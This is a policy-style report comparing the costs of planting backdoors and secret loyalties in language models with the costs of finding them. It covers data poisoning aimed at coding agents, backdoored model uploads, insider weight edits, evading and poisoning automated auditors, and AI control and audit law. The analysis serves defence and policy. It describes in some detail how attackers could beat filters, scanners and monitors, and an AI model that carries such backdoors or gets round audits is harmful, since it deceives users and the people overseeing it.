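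One proposed attack would be especially hard to stop by checking data. An attacker with access to a half-trained model fine-tunes a copy to be secretly loyal and calculates how its weights differ from the original's. The attacker then searches for innocent-looking data that would move the original's weights in the same direction. Nobody has shown that this works for a complex loyalty. If it did, someone reading the data might find nothing wrong with it, and a proof of training would only confirm that the company had trained on it. Forethought suggests extra caution with data that someone creates during training, because the attacker needs the half-trained weights to design such data.

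Forethought also proposes two ways to defeat a password without finding it. Defenders could implant several passwords of their own and then train them away, in the hope that the attacker's disappears too. Or they could train the model to obey a master password that overrides all others, and include it whenever the model runs. Both ideas depend on the attacker's password behaving like the ones the defenders chose.

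A company can rely less on these checks if it limits what a deployed model may do. Hu and colleagues recommend giving agents only the access they need and requiring approval for risky commands, since a backdoored agent must eventually try to run the attacker's command, whatever the trigger. These limits would not stop a model that slants its advice, because the model is supposed to give advice.

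## Whether verification can keep pace

Mada implanted a backdoor for about $30, and scanning a model for one costs about $5, so the attacker doesn't always pay less. Which side pays more depends on how the attacker reaches the model, what behavior they want and who runs the check.

### Three attackers and the cheapest check on each

The table compares an outsider who posts comments so that a future coding agent will run a hidden command, someone who uploads a backdoored open-weight model, and an employee who edits a company's model. A dagger marks every number that rests on an assumption. The attacker's cost per success is (*c* + *qL*) / *p*, as given earlier.

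| | Outsider | Uploader | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an attempt | $1.26 million† for 500,000 documents | $30 | $110,000†, nearly all of it expected loss |
| Chance that it works and survives | 25%† | 5%† | 90%† |
| Attacker's cost per success | $5 million† | $600† | $122,000† |
| Cheapest relevant check | Filter all the training text | Scan the model | Keep tamper-proof records of data and weights |
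| Cost of the check | $312,000† per dataset | $5† per model | $1 million† a year |
| What the check misses | Text that looks harmless | Quiet payloads, triggers without fixed wording, attackers who have tested the scanner | Poison inside the approved data |

The outsider's price is based on 10 cents per comment and the dose Hu and colleagues used. The 25% is a guess at the chance that the same dose would reach a leading company's model, take hold and survive post-training. The filter's price combines the earlier estimates of $145,000 for computing and $167,000 for people to check what is left.

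The uploader's 5% mostly reflects doubt that anyone will run the model. The insider's loss is the $1.1 million that ByteDance demanded from its intern, with a one-in-ten chance of exposure. The cost of keeping records is a guess.

On these figures, the outsider and the uploader both pay more than the defender. Changing a single number can reverse each result.

The outsider's cost depends most on how many documents the attack needs. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 for a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish. With that many documents, the cost per success drops to about $2,500, less than 1% of the filter's price. The attack and the filter cost the same at about 31,000 documents. The price of a comment matters almost as much. If websites removed 99 of every 100 poisoned comments, even an attack needing 250 documents would cost $252,000 per success.

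Developers can also defend against malicious comments with less work than reading everything. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments from web pages before training, or comparing copies of a page from different crawls and distrusting whatever users added in between. Either would take little computing, though removing comments would also remove useful discussion. Attackers could still publish on their own pages or in code repositories. They could also choose easier targets, and Graf and colleagues single out languages with little text online and models whose developers publish their data sources and filters.

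Whether uploading a backdoored model costs more than scanning for one depends on who runs the scan. A customer who checks one download pays $5, but a hosting site has to scan every model. If backdoored models were as common as the malware JFrog counted, about one in 2,500, the site would spend $12,500 for each backdoored model it scanned, about 20 times what the uploader spends per success. The costs would be equal if one model in 120 were backdoored. Poisoning a dataset costs about as much as auditing it. Writing 1,000 poisoned examples of 1,000 tokens each would cost $10, and so would having a commercial model read a dataset of 10,000 examples of that length.

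An insider who fears neither dismissal nor prison pays only the $30. But if records made exposure more than about 82% likely, an insider who fears either would pay more per success than the company pays for the records. Record-keeping therefore catches attacks and makes them more expensive to attempt.

These comparisons favor the defender in that they ignore how often checks fail. Khilar's scan, for example, found none of the 16 backdoors designed to evade it.

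### What grows, and how fast

| As this grows | Effect on the attack | Effect on the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Hidden commands survived post-training better in larger models, and simple preferences survived worse | Every test of the suspect model costs more |
| Training data | The number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same, and there are more places to put them | There is more text to read, and more false alarms to check |
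| Models released | One poisoned page can enter more training runs | Every new version needs its own scan and audit |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If developers keep to about 20 tokens per parameter, fivefold growth in compute means models and datasets each grow about 2.2-fold a year.

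The price of a given level of AI performance falls faster than that. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In one case, the cost of scoring 75% on a science exam dropped from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. A developer who needs the same quality of reader every year would therefore spend about a sixth as much on reading its training data as it did the year before, even though the amount of data grows.

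People's time doesn't get cheaper in this way. After two years at these rates, the computing for the filter in the table would cost about $4,000 instead of $145,000. But the dataset would be five times larger, and if the filter raised false alarms at the same rate, people would have five times as many to check, which would cost about $840,000. The total would rise less than threefold while the cost of training rose twelvefold, so filtering would take a smaller share of the budget, but almost all of its cost would be human labor.

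An auditor testing a finished model, however, has to run that model and can't switch to a cheaper one with the same score. Roodman and Bye report that the price of AI performance has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing, which implies that the price of computing falls by a factor of about 1.5 each year. Because models grow 2.2-fold each year, testing the newest one would still cost about 1.5 times as much each year. Training costs also grow faster than that, so a company that spends a fixed share of its budget on testing could run more tests every year.

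### One more token in the trigger

Brute-force search can't keep up. As calculated earlier, each token that an attacker adds to a random trigger makes the search 100,000 times longer. If the price of a search falls 13-fold a year, offsetting one extra token takes

*t* = ln(100,000) / ln(13) ≈ 4.5 years

The attacker can add the token in a second.

Even 4.5 years is probably too optimistic. Prices fall fastest just after a level of performance first becomes available. Two years later they fall only 4.7-fold a year, and at that rate the wait would be 7.4 years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the general decline at 5- to 10-fold a year, or 5 to 7 years per token. Part of the fall may also come from investors covering the losses of AI companies that sell below cost, as Nils Lehr argues in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article.

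A larger problem is that brute force requires running the suspect model, so the price of computing matters more than the price of performance. If the price of computing falls a sixth as fast as the price of performance, the wait is about 27 years. Better software for running the same model would shorten it.

This arithmetic applies only to auditors who try triggers one after another. Microsoft's scanner makes the model write out its own trigger, so each token added to the trigger gives the scanner only one more token to read. A filter that reads the training data needs the same compute however long the trigger is. Khilar's method scores every token in the vocabulary separately, and a longer trigger may even give it more tokens to find. Limiting which commands an agent may run works even if nobody knows the trigger.

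Cheaper computing doesn't make every kind of search feasible, however. An attacker who uses the signature-based backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described can always choose a longer key.

### Whether automation helps the attacker or the auditor

An attacker's computing and writing already cost so little that making them cheaper hardly matters. Most of the attacker's cost comes from getting access and avoiding exposure, which AI does less to reduce. Auditing is mostly skilled labor. The auditors in the sandbagging game spent about $4,800 worth of time on each model, whereas one run of the agent that Sheshadri and colleagues built costs about $3. If ten such runs could replace those auditors, the cost per model would fall by more than 99%. So far the agent is too unreliable to replace them. Even with its best tool, it found the hidden behavior in only 58.0% of runs.

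Automation makes more people capable of attacking. AI agents directed by Dabholkar and colleagues planted backdoors in small models for $10 to $29 each. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI to give moderately skilled groups hacking tools that used to require a state's resources, which they think would raise the number of attacks more than their sophistication. Automated audits are well suited to that threat because a cheap scan catches crude backdoors.

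Skilled attackers can practice evading an automated audit. At $3 a run, a thousand attempts against a public auditing agent would cost $3,000. Attackers might also corrupt the auditor itself. Bowers and colleagues needed only 32 poisoned examples to get dangerous requests past a classifier, so a company that relies on its own models to audit their successors would be wise to use at least one auditor trained elsewhere.

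Automation probably helps auditors more than attackers when the attackers are outsiders, because outsiders can't test their attacks against a company's private filters. It may help attackers more when they control the weights and can keep adjusting them until an audit finds nothing.

### Three views of whether the defender can win

Souly and colleagues are fairly optimistic about defense, although they conclude that larger models are easier to attack. They think publishing their results helps defenders more than attackers, because the attacker commits first and the defender can adapt.

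The defender benefits most from moving second when it keeps the evidence. A company that archives its training data can reread it whenever better tools appear, and the attacker can't revise text the company has already collected. Having a commercial model read 10 trillion tokens costs about $10 million now. If the price fell 13-fold each year, it would cost about $59,000 in two years.

But a late discovery may not help much. Banerjee and Aarne imagine that in 2028 Chinese intelligence corrupts a coding agent by studying a company's data filters and then flooding public code repositories with text that passes them. The company discovers the backdoor nine months after release. By then the agent has written nearly all new American code, and no one can tell which of it is safe. Although the defender moves second in this scenario, it still has to rewrite years of software.

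For someone who publishes a model, the order is reversed, because they can study the available scanners before uploading it.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* gives a different reason for optimism, which is that a secret loyalty has to favor a particular person or group (the principal), so the defender knows what kind of thing to look for. This advantage should last, because the number of people who could plausibly corrupt a leading model doesn't grow with the model's size. Adding one more principal to a list of 2,000 barely increases an auditor's work, whereas each token added to a trigger multiplies it by 100,000.

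Auditing has had limited success so far. Even when Lamerton and Roger supplied the principal's name to their auditing techniques, only 3% to 6% of answers revealed the loyalty. The paper's example from a deployed model is Grok 4, which consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its developer, xAI, said this was unintended. People noticed the behavior, so the case provides little evidence about deliberately hidden loyalties. "Addressable" is therefore a reasonable forecast about research still to be done. The paper proposes a research agenda and doesn't claim to have a working defense.

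Banerjee and Aarne doubt that anyone will ever be certain of a model's integrity. They recommend securing the company's computers, auditing its data and models, and using AI control, which means assuming a deployed model may be compromised, monitoring it, and blocking harmful actions. AI control is the soundest answer to the limits of testing because it doesn't require proof that a backdoor is absent. But its cost grows with use, and it does little about slanted advice.

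They consider all four approaches seriously underdeveloped. One of their proposals is for US intelligence agencies to test AI companies' security while private firms try to poison frontier models. The results could replace the 25% guess in the table with a measurement.

### Why the cheaper side doesn't necessarily win

A check is worth buying if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent, even if it costs more than the attack. That expected harm is the chance of a backdoor times the chance of catching it times the loss it would cause. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a model contains a backdoor that would cause $1 billion in damage, and a filter would catch it half the time. The filter is then worth $500,000, so it would be worth buying for $312,000 even if the attack cost $630. If 100 million people use the model, the filter costs about a third of a cent per user.

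For the same reason, a favorable cost ratio offers little protection. A cost deters an attacker only if it exceeds the expected gain. An outsider who must spend $5 million per success pays 16 times as much as the defender in the table, but a foreign intelligence service might gladly pay that for access to a rival's software.

Defenders also gain from sharing work. If the developer filters the data once, every customer benefits, whereas customers who each test the finished model repeat the same work. But much of the damage from a corrupted model would fall on customers and third parties, so developers have reason to spend too little. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will produce the research and engineering that these defenses need.

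This calculation works only if the check has a known chance of catching the backdoor. If no existing method finds that kind of backdoor, the chance is close to zero, and a larger potential loss doesn't make the check worth any more. The defender would do better to spend the money on new detection methods or on limiting what the model can do.

### What legally required audits cover

Lawmakers could correct this incentive by requiring audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the first state law to do so. From January 1, 2028, large AI developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. California and New York had already required transparency and reporting, but not independent audits.

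The audit is about the company's procedures. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a legal publication, the auditor checks compliance with the act's requirements for an AI framework, the document explaining how a developer manages catastrophic risks. The engrossed bill, an earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lists what the framework must cover, including tests for dangerous capabilities, outside assessments and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The list doesn't include a search for backdoors or secret loyalties.

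The closest item on the list is protection of unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification" by insiders or outsiders. That would cover an employee who edits the weights or swaps in another model. It fits data poisoning poorly, because the developer's own authorized training changes the weights.

Many backdoors would also fall outside the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The definition might cover a backdoor that let an agent attack a bank's computers, but it would not cover one that made a model quietly favor a politician. The audit duty applies only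 to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, which leaves out almost everyone who uploads a fine-tuned model to a public site.

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. Whether those materials include weights and training data probably depends on what the developer's framework promises. If a developer commits to testing for backdoors, the auditor would have to check that it ran the tests. A developer that makes no such commitment could pass the audit with a backdoored model.
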